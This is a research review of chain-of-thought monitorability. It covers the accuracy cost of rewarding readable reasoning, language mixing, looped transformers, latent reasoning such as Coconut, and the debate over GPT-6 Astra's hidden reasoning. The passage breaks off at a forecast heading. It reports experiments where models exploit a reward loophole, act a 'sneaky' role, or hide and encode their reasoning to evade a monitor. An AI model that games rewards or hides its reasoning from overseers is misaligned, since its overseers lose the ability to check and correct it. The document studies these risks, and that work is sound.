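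GPT-6 Astra's notes suggest that it solved the games largely with symbols. ARC Prize found that it turned the games into logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. One note, reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" and records the level, the direction of a central hub and the lengths of some mechanisms. Like mazes and Sokoban, these games have definite states and rules, so a few symbols can describe what matters. The result is strong evidence against the idea that reasoning in symbols fails on visual problems in general. It is weaker evidence about tasks such as paper folding, where the contours are harder to write down.

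The shorthand is harder to read than English, though someone who knows the game can decode it. Requiring full sentences would make the notes longer, but nobody has published a test of whether it would also make GPT-6 Astra play worse.

The gap between the two setups is large, but it may come entirely from better memory, so it doesn't measure how much the model loses by reasoning in words. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup condenses long histories and preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests. Outside testers can't read that reasoning, but it could be ordinary text that OpenAI keeps private.

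At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 on the standard setup and 98.4% for $19,285 on the adapted one. The adapted setup scored higher and cost less because the model could reuse its earlier work. These results show a strong incentive to preserve reasoning that outsiders can't inspect.

GPT-6 Astra's other visual strengths are weaker evidence. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, judges it "disproportionately good" at 3D rendering and animation compared with other models, and especially strong at operating software through the screen. In one of his tests, it used the mouse to redraw a photograph of him in a browser version of Microsoft Paint. Its architecture may loop, and if that allows more reasoning outside text, tasks like these should show large gains.

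But its training also changed. Raschka cites reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs for reinforcement learning, which would fit a big effort to teach models to use a screen. A model operating Paint also sees the canvas after each stroke, so it doesn't have to imagine it, and much 3D work consists of writing code. To learn whether hidden reasoning contributed, researchers would need to compare two models with the same training, only one of which could reason outside text.

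## What rewards for readable reasoning cost

Researchers can measure how much a reward for readable reasoning reduces performance by training the same model twice, once with the reward and once without. Experiments of this kind in mathematics, programming and question answering have found losses ranging from nothing to 35 percentage points. Much of that range comes from what the reward measured and how the researchers trained the model, so the largest losses are a poor guide to how much performance readable reasoning takes away in general.

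### How a legibility reward works

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A legibility reward adds a second term to the score:

$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda R_{\text{read}}$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $R_{\text{read}}$ measures readability, and $\lambda$ sets how much readability counts.

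The simplest $R_{\text{read}}$ is the share of words in the right language, which a program can compute. It detects a switch from English to Chinese, but a page of irrelevant English would get the maximum score. Other versions have a weaker model check the solution, or measure how well the reasoning predicts the answer.

Suppose a model can solve some type of problem in two ways. Mixed-language shorthand gives the right answer 70% of the time and scores 0.2 for readability. Plain English is right 62% of the time and scores 0.9. These invented numbers produce the following average rewards:

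| Method | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Plain English | 0.62 | 0.71 | 1.07 |

Training favours the method that earns more reward. The two methods earn the same when $\lambda$ is 0.08/0.7, or about 0.11. Above that, the model learns to use plain English and loses eight percentage points of accuracy. Raising $\lambda$ further gains nothing here and risks rewarding explanations that are clear but wrong. At 0.5, a perfectly clear explanation that is right only 30% of the time would earn 0.80, as much as the shorthand.

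Those eight points are the legibility tax. Training at several values of $\lambda$, including zero, shows how much accuracy the model loses for each gain in readability. The example treats the accuracy of each method as fixed, but a model trained to reason in plain English may get better at it, which would shrink the tax.

The tax can be much smaller than the verbalisation cost, because both models in the comparison reason in text. If a problem needs a diagram, both may fail, and the tax would then be zero.

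### Keeping the reasoning in one language

The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its reasoning model for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a smaller model with 7 billion parameters stayed consistent when trained with this reward, but gradually mixed languages more without it. The reward made little difference to the smaller model's mathematics and slightly lowered its programming score. However, *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) still found mixed languages in the finished DeepSeek-R1, and a reward strong enough to remove them might reduce performance more.

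*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) found a larger loss of accuracy. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on school word problems translated into Ukrainian. When they rewarded only right answers, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, but the model switched to English and only 0.3% of its words were Ukrainian. When they added the share of Ukrainian words to the reward, with a weight of $\lambda = 0.5$, the model wrote 81.6% of its words in Ukrainian and answered 62.5% of the problems correctly. The language reward removed about half of the gain from training.

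They also tried a fixed bonus for mostly Ukrainian text, which gave 62.1% accuracy, and discarding attempts that were mostly English, which gave 63.8%. So the loss didn't depend much on how they enforced the language. The model had sometimes tried English during training, and training reinforced those attempts because they succeeded more often.

But the eight-point loss came from reasoning in a language the model knows less well. An overseer who reads English could have read the version that switched, so the loss is little evidence of how readability affects accuracy. The same model, trained on Chinese translations without a language reward, improved by 7.4 points and still wrote 94% of its words in Chinese. *Think Natively* (2025) found the same trade-off as in Ukrainian. Without a language reward, its 1.5-billion-parameter model became more accurate but answered every question in English.

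Harder training problems seem to make models use more English. A small Qwen model trained on Korean school problems kept about 94% of its words in Korean. With harder problems added, that share fell to 14.5%, and accuracy on Korean competition problems rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. Some of that improvement must come from practising on harder problems, so the gain doesn't measure the benefit of English.

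The only result outside mathematics is weak evidence. The language reward lowered the Qwen model's score on Korean general knowledge questions from 31.5% to 31.0%, but guessing among four options would give 25%, so the score had little room to fall.

### Does odd-looking text help the model?

Without a reward for legibility, a model's reasoning can become unreadable. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* notes that GPT-5 has produced gibberish in its chain of thought. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower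 and less accurate.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that ordinary training on problems with checkable answers can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, even without a reward for it. Training on very hard problems brought almost no gain in monitorability, and letting the model write more during training could reduce the gain even as performance improved.

Removing odd text from a model's reasoning will lower accuracy if the text helps the model think, but not if it is only a by-product of training. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) provides evidence that one kind of odd text, switching between languages, helps. Models mixed English and Chinese more on harder questions, and forcing them to use one language significantly lowered their accuracy on competition mathematics. The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict which switches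 would help, and steering the model with it gave better results than using one language throughout.

Researchers who banned language mixing in models that had already learned to reason in two languages concluded that mixing is a deliberate strategy. But a sudden ban may disrupt a model more than training without mixing would. DeepSeek trained its model with a language reward, and the model lost almost nothing in mathematics.

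Some of the language mixing looks like a loss of control. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning models kept to the requested language less well as problems got harder, while models without reasoning training stayed fairly stable. In a further test, two reasoning models could think in any language as long as they gave the final answer in the requested one. On the hardest problems, both still often answered in the wrong language. If they switched languages only because it helped them think, they would have no reason to switch in the answer too.

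Models can also benefit from switching languages without producing unreadable text. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* found that models answered Arabic, Hindi and Japanese questions much better when restricted to reasoning in Latin or Chinese script. In *When Less Language is More* (2025), researchers removed information about the language from a model's middle layers and put it back in later layers, which improved reasoning in several languages. The choice of language therefore seems partly separate from the reasoning, so developers may be able to change the language without much harm to the reasoning.

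### Convincing a weaker reader

To make solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model to play two roles, one helpful and one sneaky. It earned reward for correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role, as long as a much smaller model rated them as correct. Between rounds, they trained the small model on both kinds of solution so that it would get better at telling them apart.

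People could then judge the helpful solutions about as well as those the model wrote before training, and more of the solutions were correct. But the model got only about 60% of problems right, compared with 80% when the researchers rewarded correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026) give these figures in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* and report a larger loss in their own version. Their Llama 2-based model scored 57.0% when they trained it for correctness and 22.3% when it also had to convince a small model.

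Neither gap measures the effect of readability alone. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that playing both roles made their model less accurate in the helpful role. Kim and Lee note that their model could not reason before writing the solution that the small model would check, which may explain much of the 35-point loss.

Kim and Lee avoided the loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that a small model could check. This system scored 56.9%, almost the same as the solver alone. Kim and Lee looked at sample solutions but didn't test whether people found them easier to follow.

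This arrangement is useful for checking answers but much less useful for monitoring. The rewriting model only has to keep the solver's answer, so it could replace a bad argument with a good one. A reader could then see that the answer was right without learning how the solver reached it.

Writing for a weaker reader may also take more text. In Roytburg and colleagues' comparison of 12 models, the four whose reasoning most helped weaker models also wrote the most. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate at 81% but ranked eleventh for usefulness to weaker models. The usefulness ranking stayed similar after the researchers adjusted for length, so length doesn't fully explain it.

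In mathematics and logic, reasoning that helped weaker models finish a problem also tended to be easier for weak monitors to check, but the link was weaker for questions that depend on facts. Roytburg and colleagues also found that scores from existing automated graders of reasoning did not closely track how much the reasoning helped weaker models, so a developer who used one of these graders as $R_{\text{read}}$ might not get text that a weaker model could follow.

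### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

A model can write clear text that has little to do with its answer. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model on programming problems with a loophole that let it earn the reward without a general solution. Its reasoning scored only 0.8 for coverage of the reasoning behind the output, but 4.0 out of 4 for legibility, so a reward for clear English could not have raised the legibility score. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also finds that badly specified rewards can make reasoning harder to monitor.

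Anwar and colleagues therefore rewarded reasoning that carries information about the output. For attempt $i$ at question $x$, with reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$, the reward is based on

$\hat{I}_i = \dfrac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an output, $|o_i|$ is the output's length, and the sum covers the reasoning from all $n$ attempts at the question.

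Suppose a model makes four attempts. The output of one attempt has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 given the reasoning from the others. The average of the four probabilities is 0.3, so the reasoning carries $\log_2(0.8/0.3)$, or about 1.4 bits, before dividing by length. If the output were equally likely after any of the four pieces of reasoning, the figure would be zero.

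Because the model itself does the reading, a private code could also earn this reward. In an experiment with simple equations, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small model when a monitor predicted it would fail, which gave it a reason to hide its work. The model left out steps, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. When they added the information reward, one run out of five produced heavily coded reasoning. That run had by far the highest information score but did badly at the equations. For this model, readable steps helped solve the equations in a way that it could not easily replace.

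They also tested whether the information reward reduced performance on programming problems without the loophole. A reward that was too strong lowered the share of problems a small model solved, but careful tuning removed most of the loss.

On graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 81.6% after training with the information reward and 91.4% after training for correct answers. However, it scored 91.3% and 90.0% in two other runs with the information reward, in which the prompt described the grader's criteria. The 9.8-point gap is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much rewarding readable reasoning lowers accuracy.

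In a later paper, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used the information reward on its own after ordinary training, with a penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. This penalty makes it costly to give old text a new private meaning. They tested GPT-OSS-120B both in its original form and after 200 steps of training to write less:

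| Version of the model | Science questions | General knowledge and reasoning | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Original, then information reward | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Trained to write less | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| Trained to write less, then information reward | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

The information reward barely lowered the original model's accuracy. Its score on the mathematics test rose, but the test had only 60 questions, so the gain may be due to chance. The model's reasoning also became longer, growing from an average of 71 sentences to 115 on the science questions. One measure of the benefit, the share of answers in which some passage of reasoning clearly affected the result, rose only from 42% to 46%, well within the margin of error.

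When the researchers retrained the shortened model without the penalty, its accuracy on science questions was 27.4% instead of 46.6%, and its reasoning was almost four times as long. A poorly designed reward can therefore make a model less accurate and more expensive to run.

Training the model to write less cut its typical reasoning on science questions from 681 tokens to 230. The shorter text was harder to monitor, and the model got fewer answers right. The information reward then recovered more than half of the lost monitorability on these questions while keeping about 80% of the token savings. On problems like these, the main reason to give up readable reasoning is the price of tokens. A developer who wants the most accurate model has reason to keep the longer, more readable text.

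Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe a similar tradeoff in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which they call a monitorability tax. A developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's performance and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power overall. This tax comes from the choice of model and doesn't require a reward for legible reasoning.

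It is also hard to say how much training for readable reasoning improves monitorability. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three ways of training models to be easier to monitor, and the scores generally improved. But after one kind of training, a small Qwen model gained 12.45 points on one monitorability score and lost 6.22 on another for the same set of logic problems.

### Costs by domain

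| Domain | What the model had to do | Loss of accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Convince a smaller model | About 20 points | Kirchner and colleagues |
| School mathematics | Convince a smaller model | 35 points, or almost none with a separate rewriting model | Kim and Lee |
| School mathematics in Ukrainian | Reason in Ukrainian | 8 points | *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* |
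| Competition mathematics | Use one language, enforced after training | Statistically significant | *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* |
| Mathematics | Use one language, rewarded in training | Little or none | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Competition mathematics | Write reasoning that predicts the output | None found | Anwar and colleagues |
| Programming | Use one language, rewarded in training | Slight | *DeepSeek-R1* |
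| Programming | Write reasoning that predicts the output | Small after tuning | Anwar and colleagues |
| Science questions | Write reasoning that predicts the output | Under 1 point, with about 60% more sentences | Anwar and colleagues |
| General knowledge in Korean | Reason in Korean | 0.5 points | *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* |
| Spatial, perceptual and insight problems | Not tested | Unknown | None |

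All the measured losses come from mathematics, programming and question answering, where words and symbols already work well and the human experiments give little reason to expect a large loss. We therefore can't use these results to estimate how much a legibility reward would reduce performance on paper folding, face matching or spatial insight problems.

*Chart-RVR* (2025) trains a chart-reading model with rewards for giving the right answer, rebuilding the chart's data as a table, and keeping its reasoning close to reference explanations. A similar reward could work on other visual tasks, but the numbers in a chart are much easier to write down than the shape of a face.

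*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about sound. Before training, reasoning in words made it less accurate. After reinforcement learning, the full version scored 77.1% with reasoning and 73.7% without. Part of its reward was for consistent reasoning, and removing that part significantly lowered accuracy. Lack of training may therefore explain some of the accuracy lost when models reason in words on perceptual tasks. But reasoning can be consistent without being easy to read, so this experiment doesn't measure a legibility tax either.

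### The missing experiment

To fill the gap, researchers could train one model on problems that are hard to put into words and on step-by-step problems of similar difficulty. The first group could include paper folding, cube stacks, matching similar-looking faces, and new spatial insight puzzles that the model can't have memorised. The model should already do clearly better than chance on these, since otherwise it may have no non-verbal skill to lose.

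The researchers would train separate copies with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, using the same data and computing power, and repeat each run several times. $R_{\text{read}}$ could be based on how well a weaker model follows the reasoning. People who were not involved in the training should then judge the text, because the trained model might learn to satisfy that particular grader. Other runs should reward something irrelevant, such as an even number of paragraphs, to check whether any extra goal lowers accuracy.

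The main result would be the difference between the two taxes:

$D = (A_0 - A_\lambda)_{\text{spatial}} - (A_0 - A_\lambda)_{\text{step-by-step}}$

where $A_0$ is accuracy without the legibility reward and $A_\lambda$ is accuracy with it. If accuracy is around 50% and each group has 1,000 test questions, the margin of error on $D$ is about 6 points. With 5,000 questions it is just under 3. Comparing the models' answers question by question would narrow the margin, while differences between training runs would widen it.

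Even a precise result of zero would not show how much accuracy models lose by having to reason in words. To measure that, the researchers would also need copies that can draw or reason in hidden states, and they would have to reward some of the drawing models for pictures that people can follow. Suppose drawing adds 15 points on paper folding. If the model keeps those points when its drawings have to be readable, its difficulty was with words, and a developer could have both the accuracy and the oversight. If it loses them, the readability requirement lowered its accuracy.

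## How models reason without writing it down

A legibility reward acts only on the text a model writes. Models also do part of their reasoning in hidden states, and developers can increase that part by getting more reasoning out of a single pass through the layers, running the same layers several times, or feeding hidden states back as input in place of tokens.

### More computation in one pass

Each layer can do many calculations at once, so a single pass achieves most on problems that split into parts. One example is checking whether there is a way through a maze. The first round of calculation can find every pair of squares within two steps of each other by checking whether they share a neighbour. Each later round joins the paths already found and doubles the length covered, so seven rounds cover every path of up to 128 steps. Writing the route down square by square could take more than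 a hundred written steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can do this with two layers per round, plus 18 layers to set up the problem and read off the answer. For a network of $n$ points, such as the squares of a maze, it is enough to have

$d \ge 18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$

layers. A model with 32 layers could handle 128 points, and one with 80 could in theory handle two billion. But the method also needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, which is about two million for 128 points, and the proof doesn't show that training would ever find it.

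They did test what models learn on a version of the cup-swapping problem, in which a model tracks a series of rearrangements of five objects. It can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results. The number of layers needed for $n$ rearrangements was close to $4.8\log_2 n - 15.8$, so doubling the length of the series took about five more layers. Widening the layers helped much less, since doubling the width let a model track only about seven more rearrangements.

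Even meaningless text can improve a model's answers, because the extra tokens let it do more calculations in parallel, though they add no layers for calculating in sequence. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra had to immediately answer questions that ended with a count from 1 to some number. A count to 500 raised its score on competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points, from 77.1%, and a count to 1,000 didn't raise it further. But a count to 10 lowered its score on a numerical test of strategic scheming by 14 points.

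### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer gets more sequential steps from the same layers. One design tested in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) runs two opening layers once, a block of four layers four times, and two closing layers once to produce the token. Each token therefore goes through twenty layer steps, though the model has only eight different layers.

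Looping suits the maze problem because every round does the same calculation on longer paths. Merrill and Sabharwal show that one looped model can solve such problems for inputs of any length if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Under standard assumptions, a chain of thought that grows equally slowly cannot solve them, so a few loops can replace a long chain of thought on these problems.

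Other problems don't seem to split up like this. To find a logic circuit's output, a model may need the result of each gate before it can start on the next. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that, under another standard assumption, logarithmic looping can neither solve this problem in general nor work out everything that follows from a set of if-then rules. A long enough chain of thought can do both. Developers who want to replace written reasoning on such problems would need many more loops, or a way to carry hidden states from one token to the next.

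Looping also costs a lot to train. A block that runs four times takes as much computation as four different blocks but has only a quarter of their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 models to see how much the repetition makes up for this. They express the result as an effective number of parameters:

$N_{\text{eff}} = N_{\text{once}} + r^{0.46} N_{\text{rec}}$

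where $N_{\text{once}}$ counts the parameters that run once, $N_{\text{rec}}$ those in the repeated block, and $r$ is the number of runs. Four runs make a block worth about 1.9 separate blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

Better designs may narrow the gap. Letting the model carry two parallel streams of information between loops raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.65. Training only the last few loops directly, a common shortcut, lowered it to 0.38.

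In Schwethelm and colleagues' experiments, a looped model needed more computation per token than an ordinary model of the same quality. It takes up less memory, but it would need less computation for a whole prompt only if it also wrote fewer tokens. This complicates one commercial argument for looping, that it can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*.

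The evidence that loops improve reasoning in particular is mixed. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier work in which looped models did worse than ordinary ones on factual knowledge but matched or beat them on reasoning tests. In their own experiments, they found no consistent difference on word problems or simple reasoning tasks, though their models were small and larger ones might show a difference. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) also finds that running extra loops when a model answers does not reliably improve its answers.

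### Feeding hidden states back in

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Coconut, in which a special marker switches the model into a hidden mode. In this mode, each final hidden state becomes the next input directly, without first being turned into a token. After a set number of steps, another marker switches the model back to words.

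The model learned this in stages, starting with complete written solutions. Next, one or two hidden steps replaced the first written step. The other written steps were then replaced in order, until only the answer remained in words. The model was trained to predict the remaining text, so the hidden steps didn't have to mean the same as the words they replaced.

The table shows results for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on school word problems and a search task. In the search task, the model reads sentences that link invented categories, such as "every yumpus is a rempus", and must find a chain of links to the right answer.

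| Training | School mathematics | Search task |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Immediate answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Hidden steps, taught in stages | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| The same stages, but no hidden steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Hidden steps, not taught in stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On the search task, hidden steps seem to let the model consider several routes at once. In one example, when Hao and colleagues made the model return to words after one hidden step, it gave its top candidate a probability of only 0.33. After two steps, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch. A model that had to write a word after the first step might have chosen the wrong branch.

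However, the model did nearly as well when it went through the same training stages and then answered without hidden steps. Most of the 20-point advantage over written reasoning therefore came from the training schedule. The written version was also a weak baseline because it often failed to backtrack from dead ends. Today's reasoning models can try several routes in text, so they would probably do better.

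The hidden steps did help in mathematics, adding 12.5 points to what the schedule achieved alone. They were still almost nine points worse than reasoning in words, although the model generated only about eight tokens instead of 25. Wang, Cai and colleagues' model did gain in mathematics, but it fed hidden states back alongside its tokens instead of replacing the tokens with them.

Coconut is slow to train. A model can process every position in a written solution at once, because the words are already there, but it must finish each hidden step before starting the next. A solution with $n$ hidden steps therefore takes $n + 1$ passes, which is manageable for six steps but not for the thousands of tokens that current models write on a hard problem.

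The method also needs good written solutions to start from. Without them, hidden steps were no better than answering immediately. This is a serious obstacle for tasks such as recognising faces, because nobody can write good steps for the model to replace. The human experiments suggest that words do the most harm in these tasks.

Most of Coconut's successors still rely on words somewhere. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, which trains a model to reach the right answer while matching some of the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in text. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes two methods that avoid retraining the main model. In SoftCoT, a small assistant model produces hidden thoughts, and a trained converter puts them into a form that the main model can use. Soft Thinking feeds back a blend of possible tokens. If the model gives "left" a probability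 of 0.6 and "right" 0.4, the next input is

$0.6\,e(\text{left}) + 0.4\,e(\text{right})$

where $e$ is the list of numbers that represents a token. The blend keeps both options open, but it can only combine things the vocabulary already has words for. Hidden visual tokens have a different problem, since models mostly ignore what they contain.

### How far unwritten reasoning has come

The most striking time horizon without chain of thought is still AISI's figure for GPT-6 Astra in mathematics, which is about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

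To calculate a horizon, researchers estimate how long each question would take a person and fit a curve to the model's success rate:

$p(t) = \dfrac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}}$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to answer a question, $h$ is the horizon, the value of $t$ at which the model succeeds half the time, and $s$ is how steeply the success rate falls as $t$ increases.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* attempts this for 31 short-answer tests in many subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on so many of them that the curve was almost flat, and the estimated horizon was 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten invented tests, with questions that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed the model would fail them all. That lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a confidence interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

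Assuming that the model can't do four days' work in its head is reasonable, but the estimate depends heavily on the number of invented tests. With three invented tests instead of ten, starting at four hours, the estimate is 43 minutes, with an interval from 10 minutes to 5 hours. The fitted curve also falls slowly, so with a horizon of 19 minutes, the model would still solve about a third of hour-long problems but would reach 80% only on those that take a person a minute and a half.

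The estimate for competition mathematics is 24 minutes, with an interval from 17 to 41, and it doesn't depend on invented tests. It is consistent with AISI's earlier estimate of 30 minutes, and 40 minutes is also just inside the interval.

Scores on individual tests are easier to interpret than the combined horizon. The last column below is the share of GPT-5.5's errors that GPT-6 Astra avoided, which adjusts for some tests having less room for improvement.

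| Test, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Stories about false beliefs | 59% | 99% | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (patterns in grids) | 28% | 92% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 67% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 62% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grid patterns) | 1% | 55% | 55% |
| Tower of London (planning moves) | 37% | 70% | 52% |
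| Puzzle Baron logic puzzles | 3% | 35% | 33% |
| KenKen (number grids with sums) | 3% | 15% | 12% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% | 12% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 8% |

The two models had different instructions, and GPT-5.5 answered each question eight times while GPT-6 Astra answered once. These differences in setup could explain small gaps in their results but are unlikely to explain large ones. Performance improved least on constraint puzzles such as Sudoku and KenKen, perhaps because filling one square often depends on having filled several others correctly.

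### Pretraining loss

Part of this progress comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss is

$L = -\dfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged in this way over $T$ tokens. Perplexity is $e^{L}$. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

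OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing, and that some changes in architecture also help. A likely reason for the link with perplexity is that text often leaves out the steps between a problem and its answer. A textbook may print only the two, and a model can predict the answer well only by solving the problem before it writes the next token.

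In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the blogger draganover collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better unwritten reasoning, and calls on all leading developers to publish the correlation for their own models. Lower perplexity may not be the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger, with more layers and better training data, and any of these could improve unwritten reasoning. The cause may not matter much in practice, since developers are pursuing all of these changes anyway.

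OpenAI also found that later training, whether reinforcement learning or training on text written by other models, can increase a model's control over what appears in its chain of thought. It treats both this control and unwritten reasoning as imperfect proxies for monitorability, and expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information, a technology publication, cited an anonymous source who said GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Hashim reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, was also alarmed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company seemed to be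 crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the looping but replied that the depth of GPT-6 Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim takes this to mean that the model still has to write down much of its reasoning. That seems right for problems where each step depends on the last, because doubling the depth at most doubles the number of steps the model can take before writing each token, whereas writing a thousand tokens lets it go through its layers a thousand times.

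A factor of two can matter much more for problems that split into parts. On Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line, a model with 24 layers can track about 310 rearrangements of five objects, and one with 48 could track about 10,000. This extrapolates well beyond the depths they tested, and OpenAI hasn't said exactly what its figure measures, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what doubling the depth might do.

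Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about GPT-6 Astra itself than about the precedent. If one leading company uses a little looping, others may copy it and go further. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper, which asked developers to report such changes.

Pachocki also argued that monitoring might get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. OpenAI's November study supports this, since it links unwritten reasoning to better pretraining. But the study also found that some architectural changes further increase unwritten reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much looping contributed to GPT-6 Astra's scores.

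A more capable model may write less without hiding its reasoning, because it makes fewer mistakes to notice and correct in writing. Raschka questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought. But shorter reasoning can't fully explain the loss of monitorability. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

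### Are the gains specific to non-verbal tasks?

The theory of looping distinguishes problems that split into parts from problems that don't. Whether a problem splits has little to do with how well words suit it. Finding a way through a maze is spatial and Coconut's search task consists entirely of sentences, yet the two have much the same structure. A logic circuit is easy to describe in words but hard to evaluate in a few loops.

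GPT-6 Astra's improvements don't follow the divide between verbal and nonverbal tasks either. Its largest gain in percentage points was on the grid patterns of ARC-AGI-1, but it also improved greatly on stories about what people believe, and hardly at all on Sudoku, where layout matters. Researchers usually give models such grids as rows of digits, so a high score doesn't necessarily show visual thinking.

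Hao and colleagues motivated their method partly with brain scans showing that the brain's language regions stay largely inactive during various kinds of reasoning, including mathematics. Yet in their own experiments, the model did better at mathematics when it reasoned in written words than in hidden states, so evidence about the brain is a poor guide to what works for a small language model trained on text.

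Measured in human time, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was longest on competition mathematics, at 24 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes on ARC-AGI-2, 90 seconds on Sudoku and 17 seconds on the Tower of London. These horizons can't show which kind of task gains most from unwritten reasoning, because people are fast at tasks they can see at a glance and slow at algebra. The same amount of computation may therefore count as seconds on a spatial puzzle and as half an hour on an equation.

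Mathematics is also the area researchers have studied most closely. Its answers are short and easy to check, and it is fairly easy to estimate how long a problem takes a person. The tests of GPT-6 Astra included nothing on matching faces or folding paper. One test covered physical intuition, but it had only 48 questions, and GPT-5.5 had already answered 99% of them correctly.

GPT-6 Astra solves about three quarters of the competition problems in a single token, without writing out its reasoning. Developers could save a lot of text this way, which gives them a reason to cut written reasoning even in a subject well suited to it.

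## Forecast: which task domains will push hardest

Robots and self-driving cars would gain the most per task from acting without waiting for written reasoning. Mathematics and programming probably create more pressure overall, because the reasoning is long and many people pay for it. The scores, ranking and probabilities below are judgements based on the evidence so far. Nobody has measured them, and someone else could reasonably choose different numbers.

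### Robots and cars that act without waiting for words

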